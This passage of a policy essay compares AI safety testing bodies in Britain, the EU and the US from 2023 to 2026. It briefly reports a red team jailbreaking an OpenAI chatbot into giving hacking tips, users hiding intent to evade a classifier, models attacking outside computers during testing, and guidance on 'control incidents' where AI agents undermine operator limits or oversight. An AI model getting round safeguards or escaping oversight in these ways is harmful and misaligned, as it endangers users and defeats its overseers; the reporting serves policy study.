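In June 2023 Rishi Sunak's government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who co-wrote an annual report on AI, to chair what became the Frontier AI Taskforce ("frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose ones). He reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary and had an initial £100 million, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Ministers copied the arrangement from the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Britain's Covid vaccines, and promised Hogarth's team the same "delegated authority". The director, Ollie Ilott, had led the prime minister's domestic private office (techUK, *Frontier AI Taskforce*), so he knew how to get decisions from Downing Street.

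The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) called itself "a start-up inside government" in its first progress report. It argued that a neutral third party had to test AI models, because otherwise the companies would be assessing their own models. It also reported that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, three leading developers, had promised its researchers "deep model access".

The taskforce measured its growth by adding up its researchers' years of experience in frontier AI. Computer Weekly reported that the total passed 50 after eleven weeks, with recruits from DeepMind, Microsoft and three organisations that specialise in AI safety, including Redwood Research. The total had reached 150 by the second report (Hogarth, in *Frontier AI Taskforce*). This is a crude measure, since two professors could supply 50 years between them, but the British state had previously had hardly any researchers with this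 experience.

In November 2023, at the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The institute's main job became pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before release.

Ordinary civil service pay would have made hiring very difficult. The institute's job advertisements in 2025 offered up to £145,000, more than half of it a special allowance for technical staff. The Civil Service Commission, which can let departments appoint people without the usual open competition, supported the institute's urgent hiring. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with bringing top technical people into government, though it still pays less than AI companies.

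### Money, staff and vetting

By May 2026 the institute had £360 million of government backing and about 100 employees, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprinted New York Times report. The £360 million seems to cover several years, but it is still far more than the roughly $10 million that the American testing centre, CAISI, was due to receive in 2026. In October the government promised the institute another £120 million, and £100 million for a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats (The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*).

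Some of this money has to pay for computing. The taskforce helped set up Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with about 5,400 Nvidia chips, which university researchers also use. In July 2026 the institute warned that cheap tests can understate how dangerous a model's hacking abilities are, and that the most informative tests may be expensive (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)). A model that fails to break into a network in an hour may succeed if the tester pays for it to keep trying all week, so an evaluator with a small budget is likely to underestimate the danger.

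The institute also has close links with the intelligence agencies. Its interim director early in 2026, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, according to a copy of the Wikipedia article *AI Security Institute*. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI, which gave the institute direct access to Downing Street.

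Vetting is lighter than these links might suggest. In its 2025 job advertisements, the institute required the government's basic pre-employment check, which covers identity, the right to work and criminal records. It strongly preferred candidates who could also pass a counter-terrorist check, and warned that a few posts would need further vetting. The institute can also hire foreigners, such as Xander Davies, an American who leads its red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses).

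Security clearances matter less in AI safety than they did in nuclear weapons work. Companies own most of the secrets, so no British official can grant an evaluator access to an unreleased model.

### From safety to security

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the organisation the AI Security Institute, but said that its work "won't change". The institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech, according to *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, published by its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It also gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

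The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* disagreed. AI Now, an American research group, saw the partnership as a sign that the government was moving towards using frontier AI in defence, where weaknesses in the models could endanger national security. An institute that helps the armed forces use a model may find it harder to tell them the model is unsafe.

Stampnitzky's theory would predict that the new name helped, because it tied the experts to security, which every government already wants. The institute has survived two changes of prime minister since 2023, and its funding has grown. But the models have also become much more dangerous over that period, so its funding might have grown under the old name too.

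### What the institute found in Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to it for safety testing.

Its evaluators let the model attack two "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks. The Last Ones imitates a company's network, and an attacker needs 32 steps to get from first reconnaissance to full control. Cooling Tower imitates an industrial plant's control system. In April the model became the first to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A month later the institute reported that a newer version had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance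 rapidly in new AISI tests*).

With only ten attempts, some of the improvement from three to six may be luck. The success at Cooling Tower is less likely to be luck because every earlier model had failed there. The simulated networks had no defenders trying to throw the attacker out, so the test shows what the model could do to a poorly guarded network and is weaker evidence about a well-guarded one.

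The institute published its first findings six days after Anthropic announced Mythos, fast enough to matter in the public argument. Sceptics suspected a publicity stunt, and the law firm CMS cited the institute's evaluation in reply (CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*). But Anthropic had already decided to restrict the model. If it had decided to sell Mythos to everybody, the institute could have protested to the company, warned ministers and published its results, but it could not have delayed the release.

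The institute has more effect on safeguards. Davies's team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and got it to give hacking tips. The team reports such problems to the company, which tries to fix them, and then the team attacks again. Reactor companies also changed their designs after private talks with the ACRS. But unlike AI companies in Britain, they faced licensing hearings, where they knew a critical letter from the committee could hurt them.

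### Seventeen days

The companies share their models with the institute under voluntary agreements, and no British law requires them to. In 2024, according to Computer Weekly, a Commons committee worried about reports that the institute had been unable to test some models before release. In 2026 the American government became a bigger obstacle than the companies.

In June 2026 an executive order set up a voluntary scheme for the American government to see the most powerful new models before any "trusted partner" does (RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*). Days later the government temporarily cut off foreign users' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Even so, a British minister told the House of Lords that the institute had seen both models before their release (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

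In September Anthropic gave the next version, Mythos 5.1, only to American organisations. Anthropic had never before left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, although the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Politico then reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). An American official said the White House wanted to secure American systems first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. That is a reasonable aim when a model can break into other people's computers, but it made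 a close ally's testing depend on American permission.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had withdrawn the request (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026)). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The next day the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The government did not publish a full list, so it is unclear whether the institute was testing Mythos 5.1. Narayan said he was very confident that Britain could test the latest models, but conceded that a country depending on foreign technology should not assume any arrangement is permanent (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

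In this case a foreign government kept British officials from the evidence, and British law gave them no way to object. In 1945 the obstruction came from within the same government, where General Groves could keep American scientists' warnings from their president.

### The law that did not arrive

The Labour government elected in July 2024 initially promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. It also promised to put the institute on a statutory footing (Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*). In March 2025 a minister said the government still wanted to legislate (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). In December an MP called it "profoundly disappointing" that no AI bill would come in that session (Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025)).

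In June 2026 the government told the House of Lords that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use because AI has so many uses (Parallel Parliament, 2026). This approach makes sense for a program that reads X-rays, because a medical regulator knows what a good reading looks like. But it does little about a model that attacks outside computers while its developer is still testing it, which happened several times in 2026.

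As of 30 November 2026, Britain had no statute on frontier AI, and the institute had no legal power to demand access to a model. In October, ministers announced more limited measures, including changes to planned cyber security legislation and new procedures for AI incidents (Muncaster, 2026, in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, has acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be enough, and says he wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to discuss AI. On 30 November he was due to warn a parliamentary committee that rapid progress in frontier models also brought "huge risks" (Cyprus Mail, 2026, in *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI*).

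The institute is also easy to move because no statute establishes it. When Burnham took office in July 2026, he broke up DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to Global Government Forum's *New UK prime minister unveils plan to ‘rewire government’*. That brought it closer to the prime minister, but the Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that the wider reorganisation would create uncertainty and a loss of focus. A less interested prime minister could close the institute, much as Nixon closed his science office.

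### The European Union starts with law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, as well as particular uses of AI. Its heaviest duties fall on developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. The European Commission, the Union's executive, enforces them through its AI Office, set up in 2024.

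Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to:

- demand documents and information from a developer;
- evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code;
- require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model;
- fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

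For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million.

The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A developer does not need the Commission's permission to release a model, so these powers mostly apply after a model is released. In that respect the Commission is weaker than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose licence a company needs before it builds a reactor.

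### Sixty experts and the qualified alert

Article 68 of the act requires a scientific panel of independent experts to support enforcement. The Commission selects members for their current scientific or technical expertise, and they must be independent of AI developers and able to work objectively (*Article 68*). Members may not work for a developer or have a contract with one during their term, and their declarations of interest are public (Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*).

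This is stricter than the practice at the US Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards in 1956, when the committee's chairman also helped to run the division that promoted reactors. It makes experts harder to recruit, because many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that make them. Britain avoids this problem by hiring people after they leave a company, but they may then want to go back.

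The European Commission advertised for 60 members of its AI scientific panel in June 2025, for renewable terms of two years (European Commission, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025). It appointed them on 1 June 2026 (according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*), only two months before the enforcement powers began.

The panel's most important right is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The panel may do so if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. A simple majority of all the members must agree, and the alert must give reasons (Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025)). With 60 members, that means 31 people. If the members need more information first, they can ask the Commission to demand it from the developer,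 but they cannot demand it themselves.

An alert gives the Commission grounds to investigate but does not oblige it to act. The American Energy Secretary, by contrast, must publicly accept or reject each recommendation from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The panel sends its alerts over a secure channel, so the public may not hear about one for some time, and it is unclear whether the panel has issued any.

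### Two incomplete systems

| | Britain's AI Security Institute | The EU's AI Office and scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Developers share models voluntarily, and Washington has interrupted this | The Commission can require access; the panel must go through the Commission |
| Voice | Staff advise ministers from inside the Cabinet Office and publish findings | The panel has a legal right to send alerts |
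| Technical capacity | About 100 staff who test models themselves | A larger office with many other tasks, plus 60 outside advisers |
| Power to stop | None | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model; the panel cannot |

The European Union's law has so far not given it better access than Britain to the most dangerous models, although the European system looks better on paper. The Union's cyber security agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September 2026 only after months of talks, and it did not get Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The British institute had tested the first Mythos in April. The act mainly covers models that companies offer in Europe, so it probably gives the Commission little power over a model that a company supplies only to Americans.

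The AI Office also has less capacity for testing. In 2025 it had more than 125 staff, but they dealt with industrial policy and research funding as well as safety. That year it offered contractors about €9 million to help it assess risks such as biological weapons and loss of control.

Industry has complained that the Union regulates too much. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked it to delay parts of the AI Act for two years, arguing that unclear and overlapping rules would hold Europe back. The same month Meta refused to sign the voluntary code that explains how developers can comply, saying the code went beyond the act. The Commission kept to its date for the rules on general-purpose models, but the Union later postponed those on high-risk uses.

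In Britain the main complaint is that the state does too little. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) argued that voluntary testing was failing to provide proper assurance that AI systems were safe, and called for statutory powers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that the government's AI Security Institute can't count on early access to new models, and want it to do more work that doesn't require such access, such as helping to set standards for private British firms that check AI systems. Several other national institutes already use Inspect, its free testing software.

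The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a Commons report of 18 November, praised the institute's work but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The committee wants an AI safety bill in the next session of Parliament. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, the institute would supply the evidence, and a separate regulator could pause dangerous training or forbid a release.

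The argument for a separate regulator resembles the argument for splitting the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The institute depends on the companies' goodwill, so it would be awkward for it to issue bans against them as well. But a separate regulator would still need the institute's findings, and companies might share less with the institute if they knew an enforcer would read the results.

Its reach would also be limited. It could keep a model off the British market, but it could not stop an American company from training one in California. It also could not recall a Chinese open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, once people had copied it.

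## AI safety expertise inside the United States government, 2023 to 2026

British MPs want a power to pause dangerous AI training runs. Congress could create that power, since most of the leading developers are American companies, but it has not done so. The government's main AI testers work in a small Commerce Department office that has had three names in three years, depends on voluntary agreements and has no statute of its own.

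### From Biden's institute to Lutnick's centre

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023, and his administration announced the AI Safety Institute two days later. The Commerce Department put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards and does not regulate companies. In April 2024 the department made Paul Christiano the institute's head of AI safety. He had led research at OpenAI on getting language models to do what people want, and had warned for years that advanced AI might escape human control. So the government at first turned to people who were already warning about the risk, as Haas would expect.

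The US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release, but did not provide for publishing the results or cover other leading developers. The institute started with a budget of $10 million, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute*.

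NIST had people who could test software but few who knew how to build a bomb or make a nerve agent, so in November 2024 the institute set up the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which brought in specialists from the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments. A month earlier, a presidential memorandum had assigned the institute to deal with the companies, the National Security Agency (NSA) to run classified tests of hacking ability, and the Energy Department to test for nuclear dangers. The security agencies therefore had a large part in the plan before Donald Trump returned to office.

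Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The institute survived because the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, decided to keep it. In June he announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST (NIST (2025)). In a speech in May, he had said of the industry, "We're not going to regulate it," but also that people wanted somewhere to ask whether a model was safe (ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

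The new mandate kept the testing but added duties that were in some tension with it. CAISI was to protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and help the United States dominate international AI standards. The Atomic Energy Commission had also promoted an industry while judging its safety, but unlike CAISI, it had the power to refuse licences.

### Cleared experts and a private model

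The Energy Department's work with Anthropic is the clearest case of people with nuclear clearances testing a private company's model. Anthropic wanted to know whether its chatbot, Claude, could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Its own staff could not easily find out, because checking an answer about bomb design requires knowledge of Restricted Data.

From April 2024, specialists from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) questioned Anthropic's model Claude in a top secret environment. Anthropic did not publish what they found. The NNSA drew up a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation from an innocent one about, say, nuclear medicine, in a form it could share with Anthropic's engineers. The engineers used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations automatically. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier had sorted 96 per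 cent of conversations correctly in preliminary tests and was already in use on some of Claude's traffic.

This arrangement let the government keep bomb design secret from Anthropic, and let Anthropic keep the inner workings of its model secret from the government. But outsiders can't check the result, and a score of 96 per cent on test conversations may not hold for users who try to hide what they want. If Claude did badly at bomb design, it might only have lacked the relevant facts, in which case the test would be a poor guide to how the next model would do.

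Anthropic had good commercial reasons to cooperate, since no company wants to be known for a chatbot that helped someone build a bomb. The NNSA also had the advantage, rare among AI evaluators, of already knowing the right answers, because the government had been designing nuclear weapons for eighty years. Evaluators have no comparable answers to check against when they test whether a model will deceive its developers.

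### A director gone within days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to run CAISI, but he was out within days. Burns came from the AI safety community. He had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and was known for research on how people might supervise models more capable than themselves.

Accounts disagree about why Burns left. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes a Commerce official who said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction while Burns was still "in the onboarding process". Other reports, which rely mostly on unnamed sources, say that the White House forced him out. According to MeriTalk, The Washington Post reported that the White House did so after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. The Hill reported that he was removed four days after he started because of his ties to the company,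 which had clashed with the administration (cited in PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*).

The Anthropic explanation is probably right, since several news organisations reported it separately and the department offered no other reason. It implies that nobody in the White House checked Burns's career, which was public, before he was chosen. There is a reasonable argument against letting people test their former employer's products, and the European Union bars members of its scientific panel from working for developers during their terms. But a conflict-of-interest rule would have let Burns keep the job while keeping him away from Anthropic's models or making him sell any shares.

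Burns also had less protection than Oppenheimer, who received written charges and a hearing. The White House apparently only had to ask Burns to resign.

Commerce replaced him with Chris Fall, who had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. On 5 May, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the agreements let government evaluators test models before and after release, support testing in classified environments and allow members of TRAINS to take part. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

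Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, which let testers check whether a model could produce something like a nerve agent recipe. A refusal from an ordinary chatbot shows only that the safeguard worked that time, and the model might still give the recipe to someone who stole it or found a way past the safeguard.

### What Executive Order 14409 says

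The agreements were less than a month old when Trump changed who was in charge. Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, whose text is in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3 does four things:

- It gives the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking.
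- It has the NSA's director decide, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- It asks for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", and could work with it to choose the partners.
- It says that nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence or permit for new models.

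Breaking Defense (2026) described the 30 days as early access before publication, but the order counts them back from the release to trusted partners. If a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks on 1 March and to the public on 1 May, the government could get it as early as 30 January, three months before the public. Because the limit is "up to" 30 days, a developer could also offer only two. The order doesn't specify what happens if a developer skips the partners and releases the model to everyone at once.

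Breaking Defense also reported that companies can't opt out of NSA oversight, because the order requires the agency to run its benchmarks. This is true in the limited sense that the NSA can test any model it can obtain and put it in the covered category without the developer's agreement. But section 3 doesn't require a company to hand over an unreleased model, or to delay one that the NSA considers dangerous.

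The order does not mention CAISI. It directs the lead agencies to consult the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, and several other officials. It defines a covered frontier model entirely by hacking ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a virus more contagious would not be covered, even if biologists were worried about it. The Congressional Research Service saw a shift from the safety concerns of Biden's order towards security, and noted that this order provides no new money.

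This fits Stampnitzky's theory better than Haas's. Safety researchers had warned about dangerous models for years, but when one arrived, the White House treated it as a cybersecurity problem and gave the lead to agencies that already handled such problems.

### The order to stop publishing

About a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. The Journal cited unnamed "people familiar with the matter", who said that the officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and that the White House had also told CAISI to take down its May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI (Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of the Journal's report).

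A White House spokeswoman, speaking on the record, neither confirmed nor denied this. She said many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. The Journal's sources said some officials were annoyed with Cairncross because they thought the order assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing. CAISI continued testing models and advising other agencies.

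OpenAI sided with CAISI and called for it to have more resources and responsibilities. This is some evidence that the centre's tests were good, because OpenAI had direct experience of them. But a company might also prefer a friendly civilian tester that has no power to delay releases over a security agency that could find ways to slow them down.

The centre still published some work. On 17 July NIST (2026) released its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it probably the most capable such model when it came out in June. Overall, it was about as capable as an American model released six months earlier, and at hacking it was about as capable as one released four months earlier. Officials in Washington welcome findings that Chinese developers are behind, and publishing this one embarrassed no American company. The instruction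 may therefore have applied mainly to American models, or officials may have made an exception.

In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing reports on how safely certain systems performed, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

### Power to stop, in another office

On 12 June 2026, ten days after signing an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement, the administration imposed export controls that led Anthropic to take models offline entirely (Axios' *They screwed us* (2026)). The White House said it had first threatened the controls after learning that Anthropic had given access to Mythos to an organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source familiar with the administration's thinking also complained that Anthropic did not know how to talk to it.

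The American government can sometimes stop a model, and can do so very quickly. But it did this under export laws, which restrict who may receive a technology and don't require anyone to show that the technology is unsafe. CAISI had no power to delay a model it found dangerous, while officials elsewhere could take one off the market without any finding from CAISI. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also normally administers export controls on civilian technology.

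Anthropic's problem was partly that several officials were competing to run AI policy. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported on 18 June that Cairncross and Bessent had clashed, although both had wanted the new order. Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, who did not usually deal with AI, became involved after Bessent raised worries about Mythos and banks. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had led AI policy, left the job in March, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan was about to leave.

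Fall resigned in July after about three months. The Commerce Department said that NIST's new director, Arvind Raman, would also run CAISI, and that it expected to name a permanent CAISI director in the coming weeks (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). It had not done so by early November. Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University, had been at NIST for three weeks when he took on the second job. PYMNTS noted that the White House had not named CAISI among the agencies developing Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws.

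### "Super intelligence"

Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and in the autumn he ordered federal agencies to use it in official communications and in documents that no statute governs (ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). By mid-October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The change removed "AI" from the center's name, which had already lost the word "safety" in 2025. Its duties hardly changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes it as industry's main point of contact, responsible for leading "unclassified evaluations" of dangers such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons.

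On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton and Ferguson are lawyers, Michael and Kupor came from technology business and investment, and none of the four has worked as an AI safety researcher.

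The force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days to decide how the government should handle the technology. It also agreed to commission a report on AI risks from the President's science advisers. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) lists three subjects for the report: cyber security and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and "model control and accountability". Michael is to build a system through which companies warn the government early about breaches and other incidents. The force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification, but it is unclear how they would respond to it, since the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to the White House.

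The renamed centre soon published guidance on a problem familiar to AI safety researchers. In NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the centre, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency set out ten voluntary practices for companies to handle "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that undermine the limits its operator has set or prevent human oversight. The agencies advise companies to watch for such behaviour, be able to shut it down, check that containment works before restarting the agent, and notify the government. Companies face no penalty for ignoring this advice, but three agencies now had instructions for a loss of control that many officials had thought of as science fiction in 2023.

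The centre also relies on outside firms for tests that it could not easily build alone. On 28 October, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose chemistry as the subject under a research agreement from February 2025. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which were right about half the time, and the best model was right about 67 per cent of the time. Even when a model identified a possible harmful use for a question, it usually answered. Scale keeps the questions private because training on them could raise a model's score without making it better at chemistry.

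### Who holds a clearance

There appears to be no published count of AI evaluators with security clearances, whether in the government, at AI companies or among independent researchers.

Government evaluators are the most likely to have security clearances. Members of TRAINS who come from the Pentagon or the nuclear laboratories often need them for their ordinary work. Some of the centre's own staff presumably have them too, because the May agreements allow classified testing. But the centre's official duty is to lead unclassified evaluations, which suggests that other agencies lead the classified ones.

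A few company employees also hold security clearances. When OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to put one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, it said researchers with clearances would advise on safety. Because an agency has to sponsor each clearance, the companies that work most closely with the Pentagon and the national laboratories are likely to have the most cleared employees. The US citizenship requirement also excludes many AI researchers.

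Independent researchers have the hardest time finding a sponsor for a security clearance. Until 2026 this made little difference to most of them, because a company could show an unreleased model to anyone it trusted. The NSA's benchmarks changed that by making a central part of AI testing classified. A university researcher who thinks the NSA has set its threshold too high must now have a clearance and a need to know before she can examine how the agency reached it. The order lets agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but officials decide when that is.

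### More weight or less independence

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The Associated Press also put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

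Some people think, with some reason, that moving AI testing closer to the White House and the security agencies could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The NSA has secure buildings and staff who break into foreign networks, so it can judge a model's hacking ability in ways that a standards laboratory can't. A president is also more likely to read a warning from his intelligence director than one from a Commerce Department office he may not know. Britain's AI Security Institute gained a good deal from its links with Downing Street and GCHQ.

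Critics worry that officials may alter or suppress findings that trouble the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and executive discretion, and pushes aside risks to consumers and civil rights. Tech Policy Press made a related argument against classifying the benchmarks. The informality of the reported arrangement is also a danger, because if an official asked the centre by phone to soften a conclusion, there might be no document for Congress to demand later.

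So far the critics have more evidence. The centre has the same budget the institute started with, even though the models have become far more dangerous, and the June order gave it neither money nor a named role. Its director's post is still vacant. The reactor safety committee became harder to ignore in 1957 because Congress made its letters public, whereas the centre has apparently published fewer of its findings since the White House took a closer interest. But this evidence isn't conclusive. If the centre's evaluators had persuaded officials to hold back a dangerous model this summer, the test and the argument would probably both be secret, so outsiders wouldn't know.

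### The 120 days and the bills

The Super Intelligence Force's 120 days end on about 12 February 2027. In its November statement to the Associated Press, the White House said that Trump had formally established the force and commissioned the science advisers' report, but did not indicate what either would recommend. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will coordinate AI investigations and serve as the department's main contact with Clayton's Super Intelligence Force (The National Law Review).

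In 2024 a Senate committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act and a House committee approved the AI Advancement and Reliability Act. Either bill would have written the original institute into law, but neither was enacted. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of advanced AI to join an Energy Department testing programme before deploying a model and fine those that refused at least $1 million a day. The Congressional Research Service's July paper mentions two other proposals, a civil rights bill that would require some models to be evaluated before deployment and a draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers security testing of frontier models. Bills that have not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and their supporters will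 have to reintroduce them.

The November 2026 elections improved the prospects for such bills, but not enough to overcome the president's opposition. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants strict AI rules, expects Democrats to have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 40 in the House to override a veto. Wiblin therefore suggests putting funding for the centre into a bill that the President would find it hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill.

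Funding would be easier to win than a statute, and the centre could use it immediately to hire people and buy computing power. But appropriations normally last a year, and a president who disliked the centre's findings could still replace its director or merge it into another office. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, though the reactor safety committee has had one since 1957 and has recently lost much of its work anyway. Neither funding nor a statute would by itself give the centre the right to see a model that a company wanted to keep private.

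## Safety staff and outside evaluators inside AI companies, 2023 to 2026

An AI company's own safety staff can examine a private model while it is still in training, before any government tester sees it, and they need no security clearance. But the company pays them, owns the model and usually decides what they may publish. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to also admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing access inside the company.

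### Who takes the final decision

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities the company tests for and the safeguards it will require if it finds those abilities.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the safety tests and recommends whether the safeguards are good enough. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then decides, and can reject the advice. The board can reverse that decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can hold up a release. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He told the Associated Press in November 2025 that he could not say whether it had ever held up a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

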